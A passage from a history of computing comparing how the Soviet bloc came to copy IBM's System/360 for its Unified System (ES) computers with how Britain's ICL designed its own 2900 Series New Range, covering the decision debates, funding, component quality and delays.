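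Soviet customers wrote most of their own programs and did their own repairs. A translator for a language such as Fortran could fill most of a computer's small memory, so programmers generally wrote in machine language, the instructions specific to one architecture. Goodman adds that engineers modified the machines they maintained, so two computers of the same model might be unable to run the same program.

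The economic plan for 1966 included a project called Ryad ("row") for a range of compatible computers running at 10,000 to a million operations a second. The Ministry of the Radio Industry, which built most of the larger computers, first gave the work to Lebedev's institute. The institute wrote a report of about fifty pages and showed little enthusiasm. Vladimir Levin, who took over the project, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that the institute's scientists were sceptical of System/360 and of compatible ranges in general. In Part II, Levin explains that Lebedev thought large and small computers would work on different kinds of problem, so nobody would need to transfer programs between them. This made sense for scientific calculation but less sense for the management systems that planners wanted. In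 Goodman's example, a railway that tracks its wagons by computer at a small yard will want to run the same program at a large one.

### Four possible designs

Soviet officials discussed three broad policies, according to *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026), which draws on declassified party and planning files. The country could put all its resources into its own designs, buy foreign machines and copy them, or buy licences that came with documents, equipment and software. The Ministry of the Radio Industry argued that licences would be cheapest and quickest. In practice, the discussion narrowed to four candidates.

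One option was an original Soviet architecture. Rameev and Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, argued for it in an October 1967 letter to the ministry, which *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010) quotes at length. They warned that IBM's design dated from 1963–64 and would be obsolete in the 1970s, and that copying it would waste the experience of Soviet design teams. Rameev had some grounds for confidence, since Penza was finishing a multiprocessor, the Ural-25, and had designed a machine with integrated circuits, the Ural-21. Goodman, however, describes the machines in the main Ural series as difficult to program and poorly suited to data processing. He doubts that Penza built more than a thousand of them in a production run from 1965 until at least 1972.

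Mikhail Sulim, the head of the ministry's computer directorate, was at first more interested in a partnership with French companies. President de Gaulle was pursuing a foreign policy independent of Washington, and trade with France looked easier than trade with the United States. According to Levin, the French never produced a workable proposal.

ICL and Siemens both sold versions of RCA's near-copy of System/360. ICL wanted a large ally against IBM. After signing a memorandum with the Soviet State Committee on Science and Technology in April 1968, it offered to supply full documentation of its System 4 computers and their software by September 1969, to have its specialists help, and to develop the next generation jointly.

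The fourth possibility was to reproduce System/360 without IBM's help. An American embargo prevented IBM from selling computers to the Soviet Union, but ordinary Soviet bookshops stocked translated IBM manuals. Malinovsky writes that the software documentation came from industrial espionage and was incomplete. Another ministry was already trying something similar with its M-2000 and M-3000 computers, which engineers began designing in 1966–67. These used System/360's instructions, but inexperience and poor circuits kept them from being truly compatible.

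### Why the copy had to be exact

In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended System/360's architecture for Ryad so that the new machines could run IBM's existing software. Many Soviet engineers wanted to improve the design as they copied it, but the commission insisted on exact reproduction.

Soviet engineers copied System/360 so that their machines could run IBM's programs, and this ruled out some improvements to the design. In System/360's machine language, for example, the sixteen bits 0001 1010 0010 0011 mean "add the number in register 3 to the number in register 2". The first eight bits specify the operation, and each group of four after that specifies one of sixteen registers. If the engineers had increased the number of registers to 32, specifying each one would have taken five bits, so the instruction would have needed a new layout and IBM's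 programs would not have run.

The operating system, which shares out memory among programs and controls the disks and printers, tolerates even smaller differences in the hardware. When a payroll program needs a record from a disk, it hands control to the operating system, which starts the transfer with privileged instructions that ordinary programs may not use. When the transfer ends, the hardware interrupts whatever is running and stores a status report at a fixed place in memory. If the report is somewhere else, or if one of its bits has a different meaning, the operating system fails and every other program stops.

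RCA had adopted IBM's ordinary instructions but not its privileged ones. A Soviet machine with RCA's privileged instructions could have run the operating systems of ICL or Siemens but not IBM's. The Soviet Union and its East European allies easily agreed on a list of ordinary instructions, which IBM, ICL and Siemens had in common, but argued repeatedly about the privileged ones.

The eight-bit byte was the part of the architecture furthest from Soviet practice. Przhiyalkovsky writes that Soviet designers had already tried everything else in it in some form. The BESM-6 used 48-bit words and six-bit characters, and the Minsk-32 used seven-bit characters, whereas System/360 handled data in units of 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits. A 48-bit number from a BESM-6 would lose a third of its bits in a 32-bit unit and leave a quarter of a 64-bit unit unused. Text takes a third more space at eight bits per character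 than at six, but eight bits give 256 codes instead of 64. Sixty-four codes are too few even for the Cyrillic and Latin capitals and ten digits, unless letters that look alike share a code.

Switching to IBM's design would require owners of existing computers to convert their data files and rewrite their machine-language programs. The new computers would also need more circuitry, but the planners counted on integrated circuits to make up for that. In the design's favour, the Institute of Applied Mathematics found that System/360 programs used between a third and two-thirds of the memory that similar programs needed on a BESM-6 or Vesna.

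### From the commission to the minister, 1967–1969

The exact date of the Soviet government's choice is uncertain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reported that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked a decision to build a family closely patterned on System/360 almost exactly ten years earlier, at about the time IBM announced it. The official history dated the decision to December 1969. The leak may have described only one group's intention, since the government kept looking for French, British and German partners for years afterwards.

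Accounts of the January 1967 commission also differ. Przhiyalkovsky recalls that practically everyone supported its resolution and that nobody proposed an alternative. According to Malinovsky, Glushkov dissented, arguing that foreign experience was useful but copying a whole system already several years old was not. In both accounts, the original design had very little support among those present.

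Levin's bureau had six months to prepare a preliminary design. In the summer of 1967 it delivered seven volumes describing four compatible models, the R-20, R-100, R-500 and R-2000. The model numbers roughly matched the planned speeds in thousands of operations a second. On 30 December 1967 a Council of Ministers decree assigned the smallest model to Minsk, the next to Yerevan and the two largest to a new Moscow institute, NICEVT.

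Bodrova and colleagues found no plan to close domestic computer lines in the decree, which historians have often treated as the end of Soviet computer design. The decree called for a large expansion, with 24,300 computers by 1975, 40 new plants and 56 rebuilt ones. It also required planners to set aside foreign currency for sample machines and licences. The government was still choosing among foreign designs, and serious talks with ICL began after the decree.

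During 1968 the Soviet Union brought its allies into the project, which became the Unified System, or ES. East Germany was already copying an IBM machine and insisted on keeping to IBM's design. Malinovsky writes that Bulgaria, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia objected, while Przhiyalkovsky remembers a majority in favour. Agreement required two exceptions within the family. Hungary built a small computer under licence from CII, and Czechoslovakia built its own modified design. Neither was very compatible with the rest.

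Rameev had meanwhile become a deputy chief designer, responsible for software. In the late summer of 1969 he proposed switching to the RCA architecture as ICL and Siemens used it, and Sulim, by now a deputy minister, backed him. The minister, Valery Kalmykov, called a meeting on 18 December. Malinovsky reproduces Rameev's notes from it.

Sulim estimated that mastering IBM's operating system would take 2,200 person-years, or a little over three years for a staff of 700. ICL, by contrast, would supply all the documents and train Soviet programmers. Dorodnitsyn, whose commission had recommended IBM's architecture in 1967, now preferred to work with ICL and expected IBM's system to take at least four years. Lebedev also favoured ICL, as did Mikhail Rakovsky of the State Planning Committee, although Rakovsky expected political trouble with East Germany.

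Przhiyalkovsky argued for staying with IBM's design. The designers had already prepared 6,000 microinstructions and documentation for 7,000 units, and a change would delay them by a year to eighteen months. Sergei Krutovskikh, the chief designer, expected a delay of eighteen months to two years and suspected that ICL would be an unreliable partner. Mikhail Shura-Bura, the project's leading software scientist, thought the American system software was better. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, suggested leaving cooperation with the British until the next generation. Kalmykov ruled out ICL and said they should ask the East Germans for more help.

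Rameev's notes record the quarrel from one side, but they set out his opponents' arguments in some detail. The most concrete was the difficulty of starting again. Two years of design work had made the choice hard to reverse before any customer owned an ES computer. Even without a restart, the first models ran more than a year late. The factories began supplying the two operating systems with their computers in 1973, close to Dorodnitsyn's forecast, although supporters of IBM's design had hoped to have the simpler one working in 1971.

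Sulim and Rameev both left the project. By December 1969 even Rameev was arguing for a British architecture, so choosing IBM's did not mean rejecting an original Soviet one.

### Too few machines, and expensive ones

The programme was behind schedule before anyone had built an ES computer. In 1968 builders completed 90,000 square metres of factory space instead of the planned 126,000. By June 1969 a senior party official reported that investment had fallen to about 36 per cent of the plan. Bodrova and colleagues think the government wanted the money for new oil and gas fields in western Siberia and on the Mangyshlak peninsula. In 1971 another official told a town expecting a computer plant that the plant and five others would not go ahead, for lack of funds.

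The Radio Industry ministry planned to build 20 R-20s in 1971 but built only five. The next model up, now called the R-30, was not ready for its official tests. Factories built 450 Minsk-32s and 17 BESM-6s that year. Computers with integrated circuits made up only 2 per cent of output in 1972. Six R-20s that went to organisations under the instrument-making ministry that year stood unused, and so did one at the Space Research Institute. The Radio Industry ministry was delivering its new machines without software.

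The R-20 cost one and a half times as much as the faster Minsk-32, which used older separate components. Its first owners could not use the compatibility that might have justified the higher price, because they had no larger ES machine to move to and no IBM software to run.

Output then rose quickly. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimated that the Soviet bloc built 10 ES computers in 1971, slightly more than the Soviet files show, and 886 in 1975. The five-year total was about 1,700, although Rakovsky had hinted at 12,000 to 15,000. The agency's comparison shows that the machines also fell short of their specifications.

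| Model | Speed planned (thousand operations a second) | Speed achieved | Memory planned (thousand characters) | Memory usually installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 (Hungary) | 10 | 5–7 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020, formerly R-20 | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030, formerly R-30 | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040 (East Germany) | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

The shortage of memory mattered more than the speeds. Many IBM programs needed more memory and disk space than an ES installation had, and others dealt with American business practices that had no Soviet equivalent. Most also needed changes because the Soviet operating system differed slightly from IBM's. The CIA found that Soviet users were mainly running old Minsk-32 programs they had rewritten for the new machines. Copying IBM's design exactly had so far brought them only part of the benefit.

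Goodman was kinder, and considered the ES computers a large improvement on what Soviet customers had before. Disk storage and printers with Cyrillic letters became generally available for the first time. The new card readers were more reliable than the old ones, which had crushed cards so often that they were out of action half the time. Books on programming the new machines appeared in printings of 50,000 to 100,000 copies.

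### Did the choice destroy a Soviet school?

Malinovsky, a Soviet computer designer, calls the decision tragic for the country's computer science. He argues that leading Soviet designers had reached the forefront of the field in the 1950s and 1960s, but that administrators then ignored them, copied an ageing American system and eventually replaced research with imports. Levin, replying to Malinovsky, says that the candidates of 1969 were very similar in their ideas and even their general design, that the conflict involved a small circle of people, and that there was almost no Soviet system software to build on.

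Levin took a side at the time as Krutovskikh's deputy, and Malinovsky relied heavily on the papers of Rameev, who had also taken a side. Other evidence helps to test their claims.

Levin is largely right that the candidates were similar. ICL and Siemens had adopted IBM's ordinary instructions and data formats, so choosing them would not have saved any feature of the Ural or the BESM-6. The candidates differed in their operating systems and in whether the supplier was willing to explain them. Levin's further argument, that ICL and Siemens later fell behind IBM, is weaker, given how long Siemens stayed in business with its RCA-derived line. ICL's System 4 would have been a doubtful choice, however, because ICL began designing a new architecture in 1969.

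Levin somewhat overstates the lack of Soviet software. Rameev's team had written an original operating system for the Ural, and programmers wrote several for the BESM-6. But Dorodnitsyn told the State Committee in September 1969 that Soviet software as a whole was roughly where American software had been in 1960. He was arguing for more foreign help at the time, but Goodman, writing from outside the Soviet Union, also found little Soviet experience with large software systems.

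Glushkov and Rameev wrongly predicted that IBM's architecture would be obsolete in the 1970s; IBM was still building on it decades later. They also warned that copying would prevent Soviet designers from using new principles of their own, and in general-purpose data processing this is more or less what happened.

Rameev, whose Penza team had been one of the country's few successful design groups, gave up designing computers, while Lebedev's institute continued to develop its own large machines. The phrase "an original school" fits Penza much better than Soviet computing as a whole.

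### What continued outside the family

By the end of 1975 the Minsk plant had stopped making the Minsk-32 in order to build ES computers, and the Kazan plant had switched from the older-generation M-222 to the ES-1030. The CIA concluded that the ES family was then the only major line in production intended mainly for economic data processing. The M-4030, from a series for industrial control, could compete with it, but it too followed System/360. From the Soviet side, Bodrova and colleagues similarly conclude that the ES computers displaced domestic designs and led ministries to end work on them, although the 1967 decree had not planned this.

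Scientific and military computing remained much more varied. Factories kept building the BESM-6 until 1987, making about 355 in all. In the 1980s engineers built an integrated-circuit version as part of Elbrus, the next large system from Lebedev's institute. This version let owners keep their BESM-6 programs. These users were also reluctant to leave their architecture, which was a Soviet one.

Wolcott (1993), in *Soviet Advanced Technology*, describes a long list of other high-performance projects, many of them begun between 1978 and 1985:

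- the PS-2000, which spread a calculation over many processors working in parallel
- the M-10 and M-13, from a Moscow institute for computing systems
- the Elektronika SSBIS, nicknamed the "Red Cray" after the American supercomputers
- MARS, from the Academy of Sciences in Novosibirsk
- "macro-pipeline" machines and others whose internal structure could change to suit a problem
- array processors that worked alongside a general-purpose computer

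It is harder to establish how much money supported this variety. The CIA estimated that the ES family made up about a tenth of the value of Soviet computer production between 1971 and 1975, and 17 per cent in 1975, which would leave ample resources for everything else. But the ES share of complete, general-purpose computers must have been considerably higher, because the CIA's total seems to include other equipment. Its total for 1971, 905 million roubles, is close to the Soviet planners' figure of 879 million for all computing equipment, which included small machines for engineers and parts that one plant shipped to another.

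The projects also had very unequal access to factories. The military had first choice of the better chips, and much of the capacity outside the ES family was secret. Levin calls the PS-2000 an impressive success but admits that parallel processors intended to work with ES computers never had a proper industrial base. A new architecture adds little to research diversity if it needs production on some scale to prove itself and its designer has no plant to build it. The Soviet Union kept several strong lines in large scientific and military machines, many weaker academic ones, and essentially one architecture for data processing.

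Some Soviet computers outside the ES family also drew on American designs. Goodman thought the first Elbrus followed the Burroughs B7700, an American mainframe. He also traced the M-6000 minicomputers to Hewlett-Packard, and the later SM series to Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment Corporation. Engineers in several Soviet ministries were turning to American models at the same time, so a different decision in December 1969 would probably not have stopped them.

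One of the most unusual Soviet architectures failed for reasons unconnected with IBM. Nikolai Brusentsov's Setun, built at Moscow University in 1958, worked in base three, with digits of minus one, zero or one. It was cheap and reliable, and foreign customers tried to order it. The Kazan plant had little financial reason to make a computer that sold for 27,500 roubles, and it stopped after building 50. A new rector, who thought designing computers was pseudo-science, later moved Brusentsov's laboratory to a windowless attic in a student dormitory. The Setun's successor, the Setun-70, began working in 1970 but never went into production.

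### Chips, quotas and the embargo

Several countries built ES machines to the same architecture with different parts, which makes the family unusually good for separating the effects of architecture from those of components. In a later part of his history for the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, Przhiyalkovsky compares two models from the mid-1970s. The ES-1032, which the CIA identifies as Polish, used SN-74 series chips, an American type, while the Soviet ES-1033 used Soviet chips. Their speeds were similar, at 180,000 operations a second for the ES-1032 and 200,000 for the ES-1033. But the ES-1032 needed only 80 square metres of floor space and 23 kilovolt-amperes of power, compared with 120 square metres and 40 kilovolt-amperes for the ES-1033. Przhiyalkovsky concludes that only component quality could explain the difference.

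An American manufacturer examined an East German ES-1040 and found it highly reliable, whereas the Soviet ES-1020 and ES-1030 broke down often, mainly because of overheating parts and poor disk drives. East German engineers had taken an IBM machine apart and measured it, which took at least 7,000 person-years, and they used Western components as well as Soviet-bloc ones. They also reproduced IBM's operating system closely enough that customers might be able to run IBM programs without changing them.

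Components also limited machines with Soviet architectures, such as the BESM-6, which had slow memory and unreliable storage devices. Lebedev had argued in 1969 that IBM's architecture would not suit very large computers, and the largest ES models did arrive late and in small numbers. However, the CIA and Levin explained these troubles by causes that did not depend on the instruction set. The CIA blamed fast circuits that failed in the heat they generated, and Levin blamed factories that kept changing their production priorities.

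Planning did a different kind of damage, because a Soviet factory's most important target was typically the number of processors it built. Disk drives and printers came second, and service to distant customers barely counted. Goodman cites an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan that ran its ES-1020 for three years in an unsuitable room without air conditioning. The computer overheated, and the institute's machines worked three hours a day, when the norm was fifteen. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year.

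Military standards raised costs further. In January 1969 the allied designers gave military inspectors control over the Soviet machines' final development, despite protests from Hungary, Czechoslovakia and some Soviet organisations. Przhiyalkovsky says this made the equipment heavier, testing longer and prices higher, although the armed forces bought no more than a fifth of the output. Levin defends the policy as a way to maintain quality. Przhiyalkovsky has the better case, because the early machines broke down so often.

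The American embargo ruled out an IBM licence, which would have answered most of the objections raised in December 1969, and it delayed the programmers. In 1970 some of them had to travel to East Germany to use an IBM computer, and NICEVT did not start up its first System/360, which was second-hand, until 1971. But the embargo did little to keep IBM's software out of the Soviet bloc, because thousands of customers worldwide had copies and several East European countries had legally bought small or medium-sized System/360s. In November 1971 the director of the ES coordinating centre complained to Leonid Brezhnev that IBM was offering Czechoslovakia reconditioned System/360s, with a guarantee, at a quarter of the original price.

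Restrictions on manufacturing equipment probably did more harm. Soviet factories were still testing many assemblies by hand with voltmeters and oscilloscopes. Soviet buyers illegally obtained Western presses for making memory cores, and larger memories followed in the models designed after 1974. The embargo may also have pushed the choice of architecture towards IBM's. Levin thought IBM did not mind a Soviet replica, because it weakened ICL and Siemens in a market IBM could not enter.

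A shortage of foreign currency also affected the decision. According to Levin, the government considered licences from ICL and Siemens until the end of 1969 but never provided the money in time. Poland, which did build computers under a British licence, had enough success with its Odra line that it joined the ES programme reluctantly. This suggests that Soviet-bloc industry could build computers under an ICL licence, at least on a smaller scale.

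### Following IBM's timetable

By 1977 the Soviet bloc was designing a second series of ES computers to match System/370, IBM's successor to System/360. Matching IBM's design let customers keep their programs and gave Soviet engineers a tested model to follow, but it also meant that they usually started after IBM had finished. Goodman thought the Soviet leadership had little choice but to wait and see what the Americans did before taking its next step.

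In a 1991 study, Rameev matched the main ES models in use at the start of 1989 with IBM machines of similar nominal speed, and Malinovsky prints the table. The ES-1022 came out nine years after its IBM equivalent, while the ES-1035 and ES-1045 came out only one year after theirs. The average gap, weighted by the number of machines in use, is a little over five years. Because factories kept making old models and customers kept using them, a quarter of the country's 13,613 general-purpose computers were still ES-1022s, which were about as fast as an IBM machine from 1965.

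A delay of this kind does not prove lock-in, because Soviet computers were already years behind American ones when each institute designed its own, and BESM-6 owners who stayed outside the ES family had no clearly better general-purpose machine to offer everyone else. Changing architecture was still difficult, as the move to the ES family had shown. Designers had hoped that the new computers could emulate all the older Soviet ones in microcode, but according to Levin these efforts achieved nothing significant. In 1977 many Minsk-32 programs had still not been converted. Customers moved because factories stopped making the machines they knew, and a second move would have meant repeating the work with many more programs.

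Officials considered an alternative computer family between 1983 and 1985, while planning production for the following decade, but the upheavals of perestroika came before they could carry out the plan. ES installations with a good number of interactive terminals became available only in about 1985–87, when personal computers were already arriving and could give users their own screens. Levin concedes that many attempts to supply ordinary ES customers with ready-made application programs had limited results. Most Soviet users first got such software with the IBM PC.

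## Britain's ICL and its New Range, 1968–1985

While Soviet engineers copied System/360, Britain's national champion, International Computers Limited (ICL), designed its own architecture. The British government arranged and partly paid for the merger that created ICL in 1968. The company inherited two main ranges of computers that could not run each other's programs, and it had promised to replace both with a single new range.

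### Two ranges and a promise

The 1900 series came from International Computers and Tabulators (ICT), the stronger of the merging companies. Our Computer Heritage's *The ICT/ICL 1900 Range* (2003) traces the series to the FP6000, a machine designed by Ferranti's Canadian subsidiary. The 1900 stored text in six-bit characters, which saved expensive memory but looked old-fashioned beside System/360. The series sold well anyway, and ICT took the thousandth order for it in January 1968.

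System 4 came from English Electric, which had adapted RCA's IBM-like range. First-year orders totalled only £3 million, but the largest model, the 4-70, later sold well to the Post Office, the electricity boards and other public customers.

ICT had turned down the same American design. Martin Campbell-Kelly, a historian of computing, recounts in the *ICL Technical Journal* (1988) that an ICT team was visiting RCA in April 1964 when IBM announced System/360. RCA decided within about a week to make its own range compatible with IBM's, and ICT had the right to build it under licence. The team saw little future in that, because customers would buy an IBM-compatible machine from another maker only if it was cheaper or better, and IBM's scale and research budget made both hard. ICT also could not wait 18 to 24 months for RCA's machines, and the FP6000 was already working.

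Harold Wilson's Labour government took office that October. Wilson told his first Minister of Technology, Frank Cousins, that he had about a month to save the British computer industry. The ministry soon tried to bring ICT and English Electric together, but failed. In a September 1966 report for the ministry, an accountant advised against a merger because the two ranges were incompatible and each company was too committed to its own to abandon it. Tony Benn, who had by then replaced Cousins, proposed that the state offer a grant of about £25 million towards a new range that would succeed both existing ones.

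Nobody knew whether such a range was possible when experts from the two companies met secretly for three days in a London hotel in July 1967. They reasoned that if the new machines could not take over existing work, customers replacing a computer would consider every supplier, including the Americans. The experts saw no obvious reason the plan should fail, but they could not estimate how much performance the new range would sacrifice for compatibility. When Benn asked the Commons to approve the merger the following June, he said the new computers would accept work from both ranges "without difficulty" (Hansard, 1968).

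The electronics company Plessey joined the merger with £18 million, and the Treasury took the opportunity to cut the state's contribution. The government eventually provided £13.5 million in research grants and paid £3.5 million for 10.5 per cent of the shares.

David Price, speaking for the opposition, supported a merger in general but doubted that the British market was large enough for such a wide range of machines. Britain had about 1,400 computers at the end of 1967, compared with 50,000 in the Western world. He also asked how civil servants could give impartial advice on buying computers when the state owned part of the only large British maker.

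### Sixty planners and seven options

ICL first looked for someone to share the cost of the new range. It approached RCA, Control Data and Burroughs in November 1968, but the talks led to no agreement. In January 1969 it set up a New Range Planning Organisation. According to Campbell-Kelly's second article on the company, in the *ICL Technical Journal* (1989), some sixty people worked on the first phase for three months. About a dozen senior academics advised them. Rival groups inside and outside ICL were strongly attached to particular designs, and management hoped a formal procedure would keep those loyalties from determining the choice.

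Some of the planners studied the market, and others set the tests that a design would have to pass. Seven small teams each worked on one possible architecture:

1. A 1900 series with eight-bit characters. This was the cheapest course, but most planners thought the architecture could not last beyond the mid-1970s.
2. A further development of System 4, which already used eight-bit characters and handled live transactions better than System/360.
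3. A "New Series Branch", which began as a list of features that ICT's programmers wanted.
4. A machine built around one high-level programming language, an approach associated with Burroughs.
5. MU5, a computer that Manchester University had been designing since 1966 with ICT's help.
6. The Basic Language Machine, which John Iliffe had developed in ICT's laboratories with some state research money.
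7. A "synthetic" design, whose team could combine the best ideas from anywhere.

The planners assumed that IBM would keep more than half the world market, but could not tell whether IBM would keep System/360's architecture. They also expected large computers to spend less time on batches of work and more on processing transactions, such as bank withdrawals, as they arrived. They were right about transactions, but did not foresee the even faster growth of small computers spread around a company's offices.

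John Buckle, one of the six people on the synthetic team, described the contest in the first issue of the *ICL Technical Journal* (1978). The teams borrowed from each other, and a jury of ICL managers reviewed the surviving designs. The jury chose the synthetic option but asked for better protection of programs and data, closer to what Iliffe's machine offered. The board endorsed the choice in May 1969.

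Campbell-Kelly considers the technical case for System 4 very strong. The main objection was its resemblance to IBM's design, and ICT's arguments of 1964 prevailed again. But Aldrich's *GCHQ and UK Computer Policy* cites Cabinet Office papers from 1971 reporting that ICL's own scientists had warned that the largest planned model, Project 52, would "fall flat on its face" unless it was compatible with IBM's machines.

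The papers came from a government review of the industry. Teddy Poulden of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was advising the review and pointed out that even the Soviet bloc was designing its computers to run IBM software. GCHQ was not neutral, since it worked closely with IBM and needed machines compatible with those of its American partner.

ICT's argument about price proved only partly right. In 1975 the Amdahl Corporation began selling IBM-compatible mainframes that gave at least twice as much computing for the money as IBM's, and they were an enormous success. Amdahl used Fujitsu's chips, which were then well ahead of IBM's. Compatibility could therefore be profitable for a company with better components than IBM's, but ICL had no such advantage.

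### What the new architecture did

The designers wanted a machine suited to high-level languages such as COBOL and Fortran. Compilers, the programs that translate such languages, often had to work around hardware designed for people who wrote machine instructions themselves. The University of Manchester team had seen this on their earlier computer, Atlas, where compiler writers used relatively few of the roughly 400 instructions. More hardware support could also speed up common operations such as calling a routine or finding an item in a table.

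The New Range, which ICL later sold as the 2900 Series, took many of its ideas on memory and on running several jobs at once from MU5. It took others from the Basic Language Machine, Burroughs computers and Multics, the American time-sharing system that also influenced Bull's engineers. If a payroll program kept twelve monthly totals in a table and mistakenly asked for a thirteenth, a conventional computer might fetch whatever came next in memory and carry on with a wrong number. A 2900 program reached the table through a descriptor, a small record of where the table began and how many items it held. The hardware could compare thirteen with twelve and report the error, and it could do this alongside other work, so the check added little time.

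Large programs consist of many routines, each of which needs memory for its working figures. The 2900 kept these on a stack:

1. The payroll program calls a routine to calculate tax.
2. The machine reserves space for the routine on top of the stack.
3. If the tax routine calls another routine to round the result, the machine puts that routine's space on top.
4. As each routine finishes, the machine releases its space and returns to the one below.

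A routine occupied working memory only while it was running. Several users could share one copy of a routine's instructions because each user had a separate stack. Programs could call the operating system much as they called their own routines, so a compiler did not need a different method for each kind of call.

Each job ran in a virtual machine, so it appeared to have a complete computer to itself. If a program needed two printers and the installation had only one, the system could store both sets of output and print them in turn. ICL designed the architecture from the start to provide virtual machines and to stop one job damaging another. Earlier systems had often added such features piecemeal.

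The New Range had eight-bit characters and 32-bit words, like System/360, but its instructions were different and it could not run IBM's programs. It also could not directly run programs written for the 1900 series. Customers could in principle recompile their COBOL programs for the new machines, but they had to rewrite programs in PLAN, the 1900's assembly language.

Buckle's team rejected the idea of a machine for a single high-level language because customers had invested too much in programs written in many others. The planners had also asked for cheap ways to carry over existing software, but ICL did not make this easy for customers until years later.

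Campbell-Kelly calls the architecture "masterly" and ahead of anything other manufacturers offered, arguably even in the late 1980s. That verdict appeared in the company's own journal, but a milder version has outside support. Aldrich, whose main witness expected the New Range to fail, concludes that it did better than expected and calls it a truly radical design with decent performance.

### Paying for the New Range

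ICL expected to spend about £90 million on research and development between 1968 and 1973, both to keep its old ranges competitive and to develop the new one. It negotiated with Control Data and France's CII as possible partners. For each set of talks, ICL had to revise the New Range's specifications to suit different data standards and connections, and these revisions almost halted the design during 1970. No partnership followed. GCHQ's computer specialists later argued that working with the French would have added the expense of operating in two countries without making the venture big enough to compete.

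A recession hit the computer industry in 1970–71, and General Electric and RCA left the business. ICL dismissed more than three thousand workers in the first half of 1971 and cut its research spending. Edward Heath's Conservative government had come to power promising not to rescue failing companies, but it became more willing to do so after it took over Rolls-Royce in February 1971. A parliamentary committee recommended at least £50 million a year for computer research. The government provided much less, beginning with £14.2 million in July 1972, and encouraged ICL to look for a merger with an American or European company.

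Those talks also failed. In July 1973 the government added £25.8 million, bringing its "launching aid" to £40 million. For seven years from September 1977, ICL was to pay back part of any profits above an agreed level. Its profits never reached that level, so it repaid nothing.

The minister Gerald Kaufman told Parliament in a written answer that the £40 million was mainly for developing the 2900 Series (Hansard, 1975). Software for the series cost £56 million over the six years of its development, or 35 per cent of ICL's research and development spending in that period. The software alone cost more than the launching aid and the merger grants combined, and far more than the about £20 million ICT had spent developing the entire 1900 series over four years, though inflation accounts for some of the latter difference.

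### Late software and missing models

Announcing a complete new range would have given customers a reason to stop buying the old one. ICL's planners thought the effect on 1900 sales would be "catastrophic", since the factories might need two years to change over. They decided to introduce the largest machines first and keep selling small 1900s until the rest were ready. But this meant ICL had to solve the hardest problems immediately, and customers would judge the whole range by its first operating system.

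ICL postponed the launch by a year to reduce the risk and announced the 2900 Series in October 1974. The press was enthusiastic, and ICL took orders worth £21 million on the day it presented the machines to customers. It had originally planned these processors, from largest to smallest:

| Processor | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| P4 | 2980 | First delivery in June 1975 |
| P3 | 2970 | First delivery in December 1974 |
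| P2, large version | 2960 | First delivery in December 1975, announced in March 1976 |
| P2, small version | 2950 | Cancelled; a later design reached customers under this name in June 1978 |
| P1 | 2940 | Cancelled |
| P0 | 2930 | Cancelled |

Most of the delay came from software. ICL was writing two operating systems at once, VME/B for the large machines and VME/K for the medium-sized ones. VME/B was slow and full of errors when customers first received it, and ICL lost orders as a result. At some sites ICL had to supply extra hardware or staff before the customer would accept the system and begin paying. VME/K was short of programmers because VME/B took so many of them. ICL announced VME/K a year late, and even then it gave less than half the performance of the equivalent IBM system.

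These troubles were common in new operating systems, and IBM had gone through them with System/360. By the mid-1970s, however, American makers were selling systems that had had seven or eight years to mature. ICL also had a good system in GEORGE 3, written for the 1900 series. It had taken about a hundred programmer-years to write, compared with some five thousand for IBM's OS/360, and had become fairly reliable. ICL gave up this advantage when it changed architecture.

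Changes in chip technology and the architecture itself both caused problems for the smaller processors. In 1975 ICL decided to redesign the middle of the range around newer chips that held many more circuits, which caused further delay. It then found that it could not build the smallest model at a reasonable price and keep it fully compatible with the larger ones. IBM had had the same problem with the smallest System/360 machines. A feature-rich architecture was too expensive for a small computer, and small computers were the fastest-growing part of the market.

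Customers with old programs had to wait longer still. ICL had built a 1900 emulator for the 2900, but until 1977 it used this only in-house, preferring to sell the new machines on their technical merits rather than as faster 1900s. In April 1977, more than two years after the first 2970 delivery, it gave in to competition and announced emulators for both 1900 and System 4 programs. Some customers who might have switched to another maker then stayed, and some ran their old programs under emulation indefinitely.

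ICL had made it easier for its customers to leave. An owner of a 1900 who wanted a bigger machine in 1975 faced a costly conversion whether the replacement came from ICL or IBM. The experts in the London hotel had warned of this in 1967.

### The small machine that kept the old instructions

ICL's biggest commercial success of the period, the 2903, used the instructions of the existing 1900 series instead of the new architecture. In 1969 IBM had introduced the System/3, a cheap computer for small businesses that was not compatible with System/360, and sold 25,000 of them. ICL wanted to sell something similar soon, but the smallest New Range processor would not be ready until at least 1974. ICL's engineers took a processor they had been developing for communications and wrote microcode that made it carry out 1900 instructions. The company could then supply existing 1900 software with little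 rewriting. The 2903 needed no air conditioning and fitted into an ordinary office.

ICL announced the 2903 in April 1973 and doubled its sales target from 1,000 to 2,000 within days. It sold about 2,600 in five years, and the revenue helped pay for the rest of the New Range. In 1980 ICL replaced the 2903 with the ME29, which used a licensed American emulation board and also sold very well. The 1900 architecture, which the planners had expected to fade by the mid-1970s, was therefore still winning new customers in the 1980s.

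Campbell-Kelly suggests that the New Range would have gone much more smoothly if ICL had reused the old instruction set more widely. The 2903 partly supports this view. It shows that the old architecture saved ICL money and time on its own software, which was the most expensive part of the New Range. It is weaker evidence about what owners of large 1900s would have bought, because many 2903 buyers were small firms getting their first computer and had no old programs to preserve. These firms benefited from a low price, an early delivery date and software that already worked. IBM's System/3 succeeded with the same kind of buyer without any compatibility.

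Even with the 2903, ICL was short of small machines. It acquired more partly by luck, because the sewing-machine company Singer put its computer division up for sale in December 1975. ICL bought the international part the next year and roughly doubled its revenue from small business systems.

### Two unusual designs inside the champion

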